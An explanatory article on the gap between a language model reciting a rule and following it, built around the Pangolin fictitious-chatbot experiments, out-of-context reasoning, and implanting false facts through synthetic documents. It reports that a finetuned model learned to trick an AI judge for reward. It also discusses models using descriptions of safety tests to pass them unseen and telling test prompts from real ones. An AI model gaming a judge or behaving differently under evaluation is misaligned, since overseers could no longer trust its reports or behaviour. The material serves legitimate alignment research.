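# Why language models can recite a described rule without following it

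## Descriptions, examples and the three things a model can do with a rule

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often state a rule that they learned from text and yet not follow it. The rule may concern the model itself, another AI system, or a chatbot that researchers invented for an experiment. The model answers correctly when asked about the rule, but when the rule applies and nothing in the conversation spells it out, the model may behave as though the rule had never been in its training data. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) studies the same gap for facts and calls it the "Knowing–Using Gap". Understanding how this gap is possible requires a rough picture of where a model's knowledge is stored and how it got there.

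### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

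The network acquires facts because they help with prediction, not because anyone enters them by hand. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. To predict that solution well, a network needs something like the method of long multiplication, just as it needs dates and places to predict a biography well.

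Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, let the model write the assistant's lines, and train it further to make those lines helpful and accurate. Training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data is called finetuning. The data can be conversations, as for a chat assistant, or ordinary documents, which makes finetuning a convenient way to introduce a new rule to a model and see what changes.

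Whatever a model learned in training is in its weights, which don't change in ordinary use. Its only other source of information is the context window. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the current flagship Claude models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

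A rule that a user assumes is in a model's weights may actually be in its context. Some assistants have a "memory" feature, in which the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next, before the user's first message. When such an assistant follows a preference from an earlier conversation, it has that preference in its context as text. The context also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation and that the user usually never sees. Following a rule from a memory note or system prompt shows nothing about what the weights contain.

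Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, goes into the context window like everything else the model writes. So if a model manages to write down a fact from its weights in its chain of thought, the fact is then also in the context, and the model can use it as if the user had typed it in.

### Describing a behavior and showing it

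*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that shows most of what matters about the gap between reciting a rule and following it.

Researchers finetune a model on documents about a fictitious chatbot called Pangolin. One sentence reads "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and others paraphrase it. None of the documents contains an answer by Pangolin in any language. The researchers then ask the model, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a question about today's weather.

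If the model has picked up the rule and acts on it, the reply is in German.

The sentence about Pangolin is a description because it states a fact about behavior without showing the behavior. A demonstration would be a training example in which somebody asks Pangolin about the weather and it answers in German. The difference doesn't depend on style. One of the rewordings in the experiment, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", sounds like an advertisement but is still a description. Berglund and colleagues checked by hand that none of the rewordings contained an example of the task.

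Training on the description makes the word "German" more probable after the words "The Pangolin chatbot answers in". Training on the demonstration makes German words more probable after a question to Pangolin, which is the behavior the researchers want. A model trained on enough demonstrations doesn't need the rule, because it only has to repeat what it did in training. A model trained only on the description is never trained to reply in German, so to do so it must generalize from sentences about Pangolin to sentences by Pangolin.

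Marks and colleagues think it natural that training on a description of a character should affect how a model behaves. On their account, a base model is above all a predictor of characters, and a document about a character is evidence about what the character will do, much as a novelist's notes bear on the dialogue. This makes some effect likely but doesn't establish its size, and in the 2023 experiments simply repeating the descriptions had almost no effect.

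Demonstrations have a weakness too, because they can leave unclear when a rule applies. Fifty German replies about the weather don't show whether Pangolin always answers in German or only when discussing the weather, whereas a description can specify this in one sentence.

### Recall, in-context use and unprompted use

There are three ways to test the model on the Pangolin rule, and they differ only in what the prompt contains.

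- The prompt asks "What does Pangolin do?" The model passes if it mentions German, and it may do so in English. This is recall.
- The prompt contains the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and then puts the weather question to Pangolin. The model passes if it replies in German. This is in-context use.
- The prompt puts the weather question to Pangolin and leaves German out altogether. The model again passes if it replies in German, but this time the rule can come only from the weights. This is unprompted use.

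"Unprompted" is a loose term here, because the model does receive a prompt, and in the simplest version it contains Pangolin's name, which is a considerable hint. Berglund and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt mentions only Pangolin's maker, a fictitious company called Latent AI. The model then has to combine two stored facts, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Researchers call this a two-hop problem, and the version with the name a one-hop problem.

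The three tests measure different abilities rather than a single degree of "knowing" the rule, so passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

The recall question, "What does Pangolin do?", is close to the wording of the training documents, and the right answer is roughly how those documents continue. The weather question shares only one word with them. A model could therefore answer the first question well and the second badly without any inconsistency in how it was built. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* tracks both abilities during finetuning on new facts. Direct recall becomes nearly perfect within a few passes through the data. Accuracy on tasks that require chaining facts together stays low for much longer and is still low when it levels off. Larger models show the gap too.

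In-context use doesn't involve the stored rule, so a model that never saw Pangolin in training can pass if it can write German and follow an instruction. This makes the test a good control. Aardvark, another of the invented chatbots, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. If the model gets Zimbabwe wrong when playing Aardvark, it may not have learned Zimbabwe's code, or it may not have worked out that Aardvark would give a code. If it still fails with the rule in the prompt, not knowing the code becomes the more likely explanation.

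But a model that can follow a rule in its prompt may not be able to follow the same rule after learning it through finetuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave some pretrained models information in the prompt, finetuned others on the same information, and tested what they could infer from it. The models generally drew more flexible conclusions from the prompt, but there were exceptions. For instance, finetuned models could reverse a relation when it was part of a larger structure of knowledge.

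Putting a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. *ICLWorld* (2026) gave AI agents (models that operate a computer or a robot) a rule in context and a multiple-choice question about it before they acted. On the computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Some runs may have failed because the task was hard, so the failure rates are only an upper limit on how often the agent neglected the rule. The rule still helped. Without it, success fell to between 2.7% and 8.1% on the computer tasks and to zero on the robot tasks.

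When Pangolin answers in English, several things may have gone wrong. The model may not have retrieved the rule when it was asked about the weather. It may have retrieved the rule but not applied it to its own reply, for example because it treated the sentence as a fact about somebody else's product. Or it may have retrieved the rule and treated it as binding, but still answered in English. These failures look the same from the outside, and a remedy for one, such as a reminder in the prompt, may do nothing for another.

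### Out-of-context reasoning

A model's unprompted use of a description is one form of out-of-context reasoning. In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines this as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window.

Evans's main example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The user tells the model to answer immediately, without thinking, and the model correctly replies "Camilo José Cela". The answer depends on two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. Neither is in the prompt, and the model never writes the year. Evans presumes that it combined the facts in its forward pass, the run of computation through the network's layers that yields the next token. This hidden reasoning is also commonly called latent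 reasoning. If the model is instead given room to reason before answering, it writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, then concludes that the answer is Cela. It still recalls both facts from its weights, but by Evans's definition the reasoning is now in-context because the model combines them in its written output.

As Evans concedes, often nobody knows for sure whether the model reasoned in the first case or remembered a sentence about Swift and Cela from some quiz. The best researchers can do is choose questions whose answers are very unlikely to appear ready-made in the training data. An invented chatbot like Pangolin is useful here because the researchers wrote every document that mentions it.

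The definition is imprecise. Another of Evans's examples is a model solving 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) without writing any steps, where all the numbers are in the prompt. For the Pangolin rule, a stricter definition is more useful, one that also requires the facts to come from training and be absent from the context. It is also debatable whether replying in German as Pangolin counts as reasoning, since it needs only one stored fact. Berglund and colleagues require that the link between prompt and document be non-obvious and take a "sophisticated semantic understanding" to grasp, but they admit that they don't define this rigorously. The two-hop version with Latent AI meets the definition however it is read.

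Out-of-context reasoning can also go from behavior to description. Evans mentions a model that researchers trained to pick risky options in financial decisions, using data that never mentioned risk. Afterwards the model described itself as "risk-loving". Evans suggests that in such cases part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the network finds a compact way to store many examples.

### Why the gap matters

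Developers now train assistants on documents about how those assistants should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude and said that Claude's training data include material to help it learn and understand the document. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that, shortly before this, a user had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the text had been part of training. Reproducing the text does not show that the model acts on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that a key risk of training on such documents is that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it. In their experiments, though, models that scored higher on recall also tended to behave better.

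Models also read a lot of text that wasn't written for them, including fiction about rogue machines and research papers on AI safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios when most text about AI was removed from its pretraining data, against 45% for a model with the text left in. Some public text also describes safety tests. Berglund and colleagues took up the Pangolin experiments out of concern that a model that has read how a test works might use the description to pass, even if nothing in the test mentions that description.

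## The fictitious-chatbot experiments: reciting a rule without following it

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, base models that have since been replaced, so their percentages don't show how a current model would behave. The experiments still matter because they tested both recall and unprompted use of the same rules in the same models. Several later experiments also use the design.

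### The chatbots and the prompts

The researchers invented seven chatbots and gave each one rule. Pangolin answers in German, and Albatross answers incorrectly. Raccoon responds to an adjective with its antonym, and Aardvark to a country with its calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a tweet, Narwhal judges whether a few lines of poetry are positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven, with 100 test questions for each.

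The standard test prompt describes Pangolin receiving the input "What's the weather like?" and ends with "Pangolin:", so the model has to write the reply. The researchers also tried other wordings, including one written as a line of Python code, because a model might have learned to respond to only one format.

Berglund and colleagues did not want to count answers in which the model first wrote out the rule. If a model had to write out its reasoning to use what it had read about a safety test, its supervisors could read that reasoning and step in.

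The model answered in free text, so the researchers couldn't block written reasoning outright. Instead, they used prompts that don't invite it, read ten answers per chatbot for each of these prompts, and found no chain of thought in any of them. Prompts that did invite the model to reason first did not do significantly better. The best of them scored 42% with the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 37% for the standard prompt.

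### Identical copies and rewordings

In the first experiment, the researchers finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each description, for up to five passes through the data. The finetuned model scored 6% at best, compared with 2% without finetuning, and the researchers attributed even that difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. The model did better after one pass than after five, when it had processed the sentence about Pangolin 1,500 times.

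Next they replaced the copies with rewordings. They wrote five variations of each description by hand, showed ChatGPT a sample, and asked it for much more varied sentences. They threw out any that lacked a required phrase such as "German", and repeated the process until they had 300 per chatbot. The same GPT-3 model now scored 17%. In a talk on these results, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, study co-author Evans (2023) suggests that a model won't properly absorb a fact unless the training text presents it in more than one order.

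As a second kind of help, the researchers added three chatbots for which the training data contained both descriptions and 50 demonstrations each. For example, one is described as answering in French, and its demonstrations show it doing so. A model might learn from such cases that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves, and apply this to the seven chatbots it has only read about. The demonstrations had no measurable effect on their own, but together with the rewordings they raised GPT-3's score from 17% to about 37%.

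Berglund and colleagues call paraphrasing "necessary and sufficient" for out-of-context reasoning in their setup, but it is sufficient only in the sense that the trained model beats an untrained one. The trained model's accuracy is 17%, so it still gets about five answers in six wrong.

The results are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. The table gives accuracy for the four GPT-3 models, from the smallest (ada) to the largest (davinci), after finetuning on both rewordings and demonstrations of the three extra chatbots.

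| Chatbot and rule | ada | babbage | curie | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Raccoon: antonym | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Aardvark: calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Narwhal: sentiment | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Kakapo: name in the text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin: German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

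Quokka is unusual because its rule contains, word for word, the sentence that the model has to produce. The rule is that Quokka always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", so reciting it is nearly the same as following it. Without Quokka, davinci's average drops to about 25% and ada's to about 2%, the same score as a model with no finetuning.

A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (2023), raised much the same objection, arguing that the small models were probably just associating words. The researchers replied that they had repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks, without Quokka, and that babbage still did better than ada. This is some evidence against pure word association. However, they chose those tasks partly because curie did them well with the instructions in the prompt, so the models were more likely to do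 well on them than on a random selection.

All four GPT-3 models scored zero on Pangolin, the standard example of a model acting on a description. The smaller of the two LLaMA models scored 9%.

### Recall and use in the same models

To compare these scores with recall, Berglund and colleagues asked the finetuned models what each chatbot does. They used 50 question wordings that had not appeared in training and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. When trained on enough rewordings of the descriptions, even the smallest models reached the best possible recall score, but they improved much less at acting on the same descriptions. Larger models needed fewer documents for both tasks.

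Ada could recite that Pangolin answers in German and that Aardvark gives calling codes, but it got no answers right when it had to do either.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the small models may not have learned the calling codes that Aardvark has to give. As a control, the researchers gave the original base models the rule in the prompt ("Answer the question in German"), after a few worked examples of following other instructions. Small models did worse than large ones here too, so part of ada's failure comes from being unable to do the tasks, regardless of how it stored the rule.

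But this doesn't account for the whole gap. Models scored consistently higher with the rule in the prompt than after finetuning on it. This difference was larger for the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights than for the one with 6.7 billion, because the larger model's scores improved more with the rule in the prompt than after finetuning.

This changes how to read the study's main result on size, that unprompted use improves as models grow. Evans said in his talk that scores with the chatbot's name in the prompt came fairly close to in-context scores. He added that, after an attempt to correct for the in-context improvement, unprompted use doesn't improve very much with size. If so, bigger models do better mainly because they are better at the tasks. The correction is rough, and Evans wanted a more rigorous one. The ratio between the two scores followed no consistent pattern across models,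 and the researchers ran the in-context test only once per model.

A model can be quite selective about which descriptions it recalls, even when it is poor at using them. In another experiment, the researchers attributed each description to one of two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each of 60 chatbots does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source attached, which showed which source was right. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20. When TechNews had been right every time, the model gave the TechNews version in 98% of cases. When TechNews had been right three quarters of the time, it did so in 92%. When the two sources were equally reliable, it did so in 60%, not far from chance.

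These experiments tested only recall, since the model just had to name the task. The researchers also tried a version in which the model had to perform the task described by the better source, but the early results were inconclusive.

### Leaving the name out of the prompt

For the two-hop version, Berglund and colleagues added documents that connect each chatbot to two aliases, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or the assistant with a 64k context window. No document contains both an alias and a rule. At test time, the prompt refers to the chatbot only by an alias.

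The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. On most tasks, every model scored close to zero. The one exception came under one of the simple prompts, where GPT-3 models answered most of the questions for Pangolin's aliases in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, and it is hard to see another explanation, since neither the prompt nor the documents about aliases mention German.

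The result is surprising because GPT-3 never answered in German in the table above, even though the prompt contained Pangolin's name. The two tests used different prompts and somewhat different training data, so they don't show that an alias works better than a name. But they do show that the zeros weren't caused by an inability to reply in German to an English question, since models of the same family did so in response to a less direct prompt after slightly different training. In the one-hop test, GPT-3 failed somewhere between storing the sentence and producing the reply.

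### Rewarding the behavior

Berglund and colleagues' last experiment suggests that what a model learns from a description can matter in practice even if the model acts on it only occasionally. The experiment uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model produces a reply, a program scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable.

The researchers took LLaMA-7B and finetuned it on descriptions of ten chatbots. They finetuned a second copy on the same data minus the documents about Pangolin, a difference of less than 10%. They then asked both models how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review, and scored each reply *y* as follows:

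R(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · is_german(*y*)

The first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is. The second is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. An English review therefore earns at most 1 point, and any German review earns at least 10. The prompt is in English and doesn't mention German, so a model is very unlikely to find the larger reward by accident.

The model that had not read about Pangolin never learned to reply in German. It learned to write more and more enthusiastic reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The other model replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached an average reward of 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs for each model.

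Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already sometimes produces. The description presumably made German replies just common enough for the reward to reinforce them, which would fit the 9% that LLaMA-7B scored as Pangolin in the earlier test. If so, a description can affect a model even when the model scores low on using it unprompted.

Evans described a second experiment with the same pattern. His group finetuned a Llama model on statements that an AI judge can be tricked into giving a high score, then asked it for film reviews that would score well. The model tried the trick in 4% of its replies, while a model trained without those statements never did. Once the group began rewarding the replies, the trick quickly came to dominate them. When told in the prompt that a human would judge the review, the finetuned model didn't try the trick.

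Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a milder version of the effect in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They invented a chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, and finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of it. Then they trained the model in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of such words. After four rounds, half the words in its answers began with a vowel. A copy that was not finetuned on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that share. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

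The reward in the Pangolin experiment also changed how the model replied as other chatbots. It began to use some German when prompted as chatbots that its documents described as speaking French or Spanish, though far less often than as Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial for discovering the reward and that the model disregarded them afterwards. The Spanish-speaking chatbot's rate of replying in Spanish, which the researchers had never rewarded, rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, a faint sign of a more general effect.

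### Stricter scoring

Miles Turpin experimented with the same setup for a few weeks and reported his results in *Some Quick Follow-Up Experiments to "Taken out of context"* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. His main objection concerns the ban on chain of thought. He found that many of the models' responses were neither explicit reasoning nor bare answers.

Suppose the input is "Australia". Aardvark can answer "+61" or "The calling code is +61". The original scoring accepts both because it only checks for the right number. Turpin regards the second answer as effectively the same as chain of thought. The training documents have linked the chatbot to the words "calling code" hundreds of times, so unsurprisingly the model writes them. It can then complete the sentence if it knows Australia's code. In effect, the model has recited the rule into its own context and then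 followed it.

When Turpin counted only bare answers, accuracy halved, from 34% to 17%.

He recovered most of the loss by placing two short examples before the question, in which Raccoon and Quokka reply without any preamble. This led him to think that the model could plausibly have given bare answers all along but had lacked a cue about which format he wanted. He may be right, but Raccoon and Quokka are both among the original seven chatbots, so the examples also demonstrated two of the behaviors. Berglund and colleagues had also tried adding an example, of one of the extra chatbots responding, and it made davinci much worse. With one prompt, accuracy fell from 34% to 8%.

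Turpin also had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in more unusual forms, including reports, poems and a mock advertisement for a "Sentiment Detective". Accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points on calling codes and from 0% to 20% on German. Two other tasks gained about 8 points each, and the rest did not improve. Adding more of these texts had no further effect.

His overall score ranged from 32% to 50% depending on the prompt format. A ten-point difference between two training methods, each tested with a single prompt, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

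### Small datasets and familiar tasks

Berglund and colleagues describe their experiments as toy settings. The main finetuning set contains 3,150 short documents, nearly all about invented chatbots, whereas in pretraining a given fact appears among billions of unrelated sentences. To test whether this mattered, they mixed in ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when that text made up 80% of the data. This result is reassuring about dilution on a small scale, but the test was still far from pretraining conditions.

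The models were also base models. When Turpin finetuned a chat model, GPT-3.5-turbo, it scored only about 13% under his strict rules. He attributes the low score to the model's strong tendency to explain itself before answering, and thinks that more tuning of the setup might have helped.

Most of the seven tasks were familiar. GPT-3 had already been trained on plenty of German and plenty of antonyms, so the descriptions of Pangolin and Raccoon only had to call up existing skills. Turpin wrote six descriptions of less standard tasks, such as naming the month of a holiday, or giving an object's shape if the input is in capitals and its color if it isn't. Davinci improved on two of them, which he thinks are probably the easiest. These results suggest that a description works far less well when the behavior is new, but six tasks are too few to be sure.

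The scoring was automatic. The program that detected German was unreliable on text in capitals, so the researchers marked answers written mostly in capitals as wrong. ChatGPT graded Albatross's answers because simple string matching can't determine whether a statement is false.

In the discussion under *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the researchers agreed with a commenter that a model can do well on the test without any sense of self, because it only has to imitate a chatbot that the prompt names or hints at. Testing whether a model fails to follow a rule because it takes the rule to be about some other system would require a different experiment.

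Work on newer models has so far given mixed results. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, and tested whether it could infer a chatbot's name from its behavior. When asked its name, the model answered "Pangolin" 49% of the time. The rate rose to at least 84% when the conversation already contained one or more of its replies in German. The other two chatbots showed no such effect, and neither did GPT-4o mini.

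*Exploring Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) Fine-Tuning in LLMs* more directly addresses the worry about safety tests that prompted the original study. It reports finetuning five models on 417 machine-written documents about how test prompts differ from real users' prompts. None of the models became significantly better at telling the two apart when asked directly. GPT-4o improved significantly on tasks where it had to answer differently depending on the kind of prompt, perhaps because the documents brought out an ability it already had. Finetuning on the research papers that introduced the tests, a more realistic source of such knowledge, had no effect or made the results slightly worse.

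## How to measure knowing a rule separately from using it

Ada's score of zero as Aardvark could mean that it failed to retrieve the rule or that it had not learned any calling codes. Telling these cases apart takes three measurements of the same rule.

### Three rates for one rule

R, C and U are the shares of test questions that a model gets right on recall, in-context use and unprompted use, respectively. C and U must be measured on the same test items.

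The obvious comparison is between U and R, but it blames retrieval for too much. Suppose that the model has the rule available on a fraction R of occasions and, when it does, carries it out on a fraction C. It should then succeed on a fraction R × C, and the number to explain is

shortfall = R × C − U

If, for illustration, R is 0.95, C is 0.80 and U is 0.17, then expected use is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the shortfall is 0.76 − 0.17 = 0.59. Subtracting U from R would give a gap of 0.78, but 0.19 of that exists because the model sometimes fails the task even when given the rule.

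A second model might recite the rule as well as the first and follow it as rarely, but have a lower C of 0.20. Its expected use would be 0.19 and its shortfall 0.02, so a retrieval failure could explain very little of its failure to follow the rule. Writing the rule into the prompt would raise the first model's score from 0.17 to 0.80, but the second's only to 0.20.

Berglund and colleagues suggest this kind of split when they say that out-of-context accuracy has an in-context component and a purely out-of-context one, but they don't multiply the rates. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* instead uses a time lag and a difference between accuracies.

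C can depend on which model is used to measure it. Berglund and colleagues used the original base models, but finetuning may change how well a model does the task. Putting Pangolin's rule in the finetuned model's prompt isn't a clean test either, because that model already has the rule in its weights. One workaround is to give the finetuned model the same rule in its prompt, but attribute it to a chatbot that no training document mentions.

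### What the product assumes

R × C predicts how well the model would do if it retrieved the rule as readily for the weather question as for a question about Pangolin. The shortfall is meant to measure how much less readily the model retrieves the rule for the weather question, but other factors also affect it.

A rule stated in the prompt works partly as an instruction, but a model may retrieve the same rule from its training and not take it as applying. This failure also adds to the shortfall, so a large shortfall doesn't prove that retrieval failed. Lucky successes reduce the shortfall, so U should be reported beside the untrained model's score.

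The product also assumes that failures of recall and failures of execution are independent. For example, a model might always recall one chatbot's rule but be unable to do its task, and never recall a second chatbot's rule but be able to do its task every time. R and C both average 0.5, so the product predicts 25% success, when the right prediction for each chatbot is zero. Computing the product separately for each rule removes this error, but the same error can occur among the items for a single rule.

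Item-by-item scoring is better. For a rule that the model recalls reliably, an evaluator can ask Aardvark about each country with the rule in the prompt and again without it. Of the countries the model got right with the rule, the evaluator then counts how many it also got right without it. With 100 countries and the illustrative figures above, 80 qualify. If all 17 unprompted successes are among them, the model used the rule unprompted on 21% of the countries it had shown it could answer correctly. If the model doesn't know Zimbabwe's code, Zimbabwe is excluded instead of being counted as a retrieval failure. Each country needs several attempts because replies vary by chance.

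### How tests of knowledge mislead

R depends on how the question is asked. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a range of tests on models trained or prompted to accept false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

Free recall asks the model to state the fact in its own words. Keyword scoring makes this test lenient, so a reply that Pangolin was built for German customers would pass. Free recall can also miss knowledge the model has stored in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues found that a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't produce his name when prompted with the office.

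Multiple choice avoids that problem by showing the answer, but a model can then recognize an answer it could not have produced, and with two options it is right half the time by guessing. A harder version shows the model full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asks which is more likely. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents in lay language, scores fell especially on this version. They point out that its descriptions are highly technical, so part of the drop may have come from unfamiliar vocabulary.

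For open-ended questions, a second model judges whether each answer fits the true or the false version, and Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers. This makes sense for deciding which of two facts a model's answers support more often, but it would overstate how often a model follows a rule. If 30 answers out of 100 followed the rule, 10 went against it and 60 were vague, the score would be 75%. For U, the vague answers should count as failures, which would make the score 30%.

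Downstream tasks come closest to unprompted use. For example, the model has to write software for a smart oven, and the judge checks what temperature it picks. But the task can give the fact away. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favor prices in Fibonacci ratios, and one task mentioned traders clustering around "percentage-based retracement levels". A model whose edit had failed still listed the Fibonacci levels, since they are common in ordinary trading advice. A keyword search would have counted this as a success. Slocum and colleagues told their judge to look for details that the task didn't supply and to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt, but this misses a model that uses the fact without elaborating on it.

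Adversarial follow-up means challenging the model after it answers. This helps because a model told to *pretend* that a false fact is true did well on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and did badly only when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. But a model may abandon something it knows because the user insists, or repeat an answer only because it already gave it. Challenging it on a few ordinary true facts would show how easily it changes its answers in general.

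### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They use three criteria. *Generality* means that the model uses the fact even in tasks and reasoning indirectly related to it. *Robustness* means that the model keeps to the fact when it examines the fact critically or someone argues against it. The third criterion, *internal representations*, is whether the model's activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers) for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements.

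They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to a law of gravity with an inverse cube, and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. They compared three methods:

- Prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers used the most effective.
- Mechanistic editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit finds where the network stores an association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, and overwrites it.
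- Synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The researchers finetuned the model on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Prompting and SDF both generalized well. The models used most of the facts in practical tasks and in rough estimates several steps removed from them, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hotter ovens wear out. Results in the practical tasks were worse for the most blatantly false facts. Mechanistic editing often changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent account of the rest.

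Here the prompted model's performance roughly measures C, and the SDF model's roughly measures U. For most facts the shortfall was small, unlike in the Pangolin experiments. Several differences could explain this. The test covered facts about the world rather than rules of conduct, and the model was much newer and trained on over a hundred times as many documents per fact. The model could also write the fact down before using it, which a strict test of unprompted use would not allow.

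Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows why a recall test can't replace a test of use. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. This made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the fact, but models trained on more diverse documents used it much more in tasks and estimates.

Models held to a fact more robustly when they were taught it through SDF than through prompting. The researchers told the models that they had been finetuned on something false and should use common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text, and had Claude argue with them for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models mostly kept to it, except for some of the most implausible facts, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Letting an SDF-trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer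 made almost no difference, and the model rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

A single model could still pass one test and fail another. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

To examine internal representations, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and sort statements into true and false. After either prompting or SDF, the probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. So probes can classify a fact given in the prompt as true even if the model abandons it when challenged.

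In a harder test, the researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Catching a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected those words.

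### False facts in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the same effect from a prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact between tags in the system prompt. Then they put a new false fact between the tags and asked the model about it.

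The paper's main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. "Belief" here means only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it nearly always cited the prompt. A normal in-context test would count those answers as successes, so a high C may partly reflect a tendency to go along with the prompt, which doesn't help in the same way when the fact is in the weights.

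When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the original model stuck to it in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after the document training. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source, raised this to 55%. However, models trained with SDF on the individual fact were more resistant to challenges.

The reinforcement learning rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have taught the model to stop citing the prompt. To check this without relying on what the model wrote, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. After document training,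 the averages were 0.013 and 0.010.

This is evidence that the trained model doesn't internally mark the fact as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the change is unrelated to accepting a particular fact. The behavioral result may not extend to larger models. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts after training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it kept citing the prompt.

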